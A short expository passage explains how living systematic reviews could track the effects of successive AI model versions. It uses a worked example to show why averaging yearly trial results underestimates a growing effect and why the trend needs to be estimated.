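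Researchers can also keep the evidence summary current with a living review, which is a systematic review that they update whenever important new studies appear. An AI version would depend on studies that name their exact model version and measure similar outcomes, which many published results don't do. A reviewer can usually average five trials of the same drug, but trials of successive AI models may show a changing effect. Suppose four yearly trials find that AI makes success 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.2 times as likely. The average is 1.5, which is too low an estimate for the newest model. The review would need to estimate the trend, using the older trials mainly to show how fast the effect is growing.
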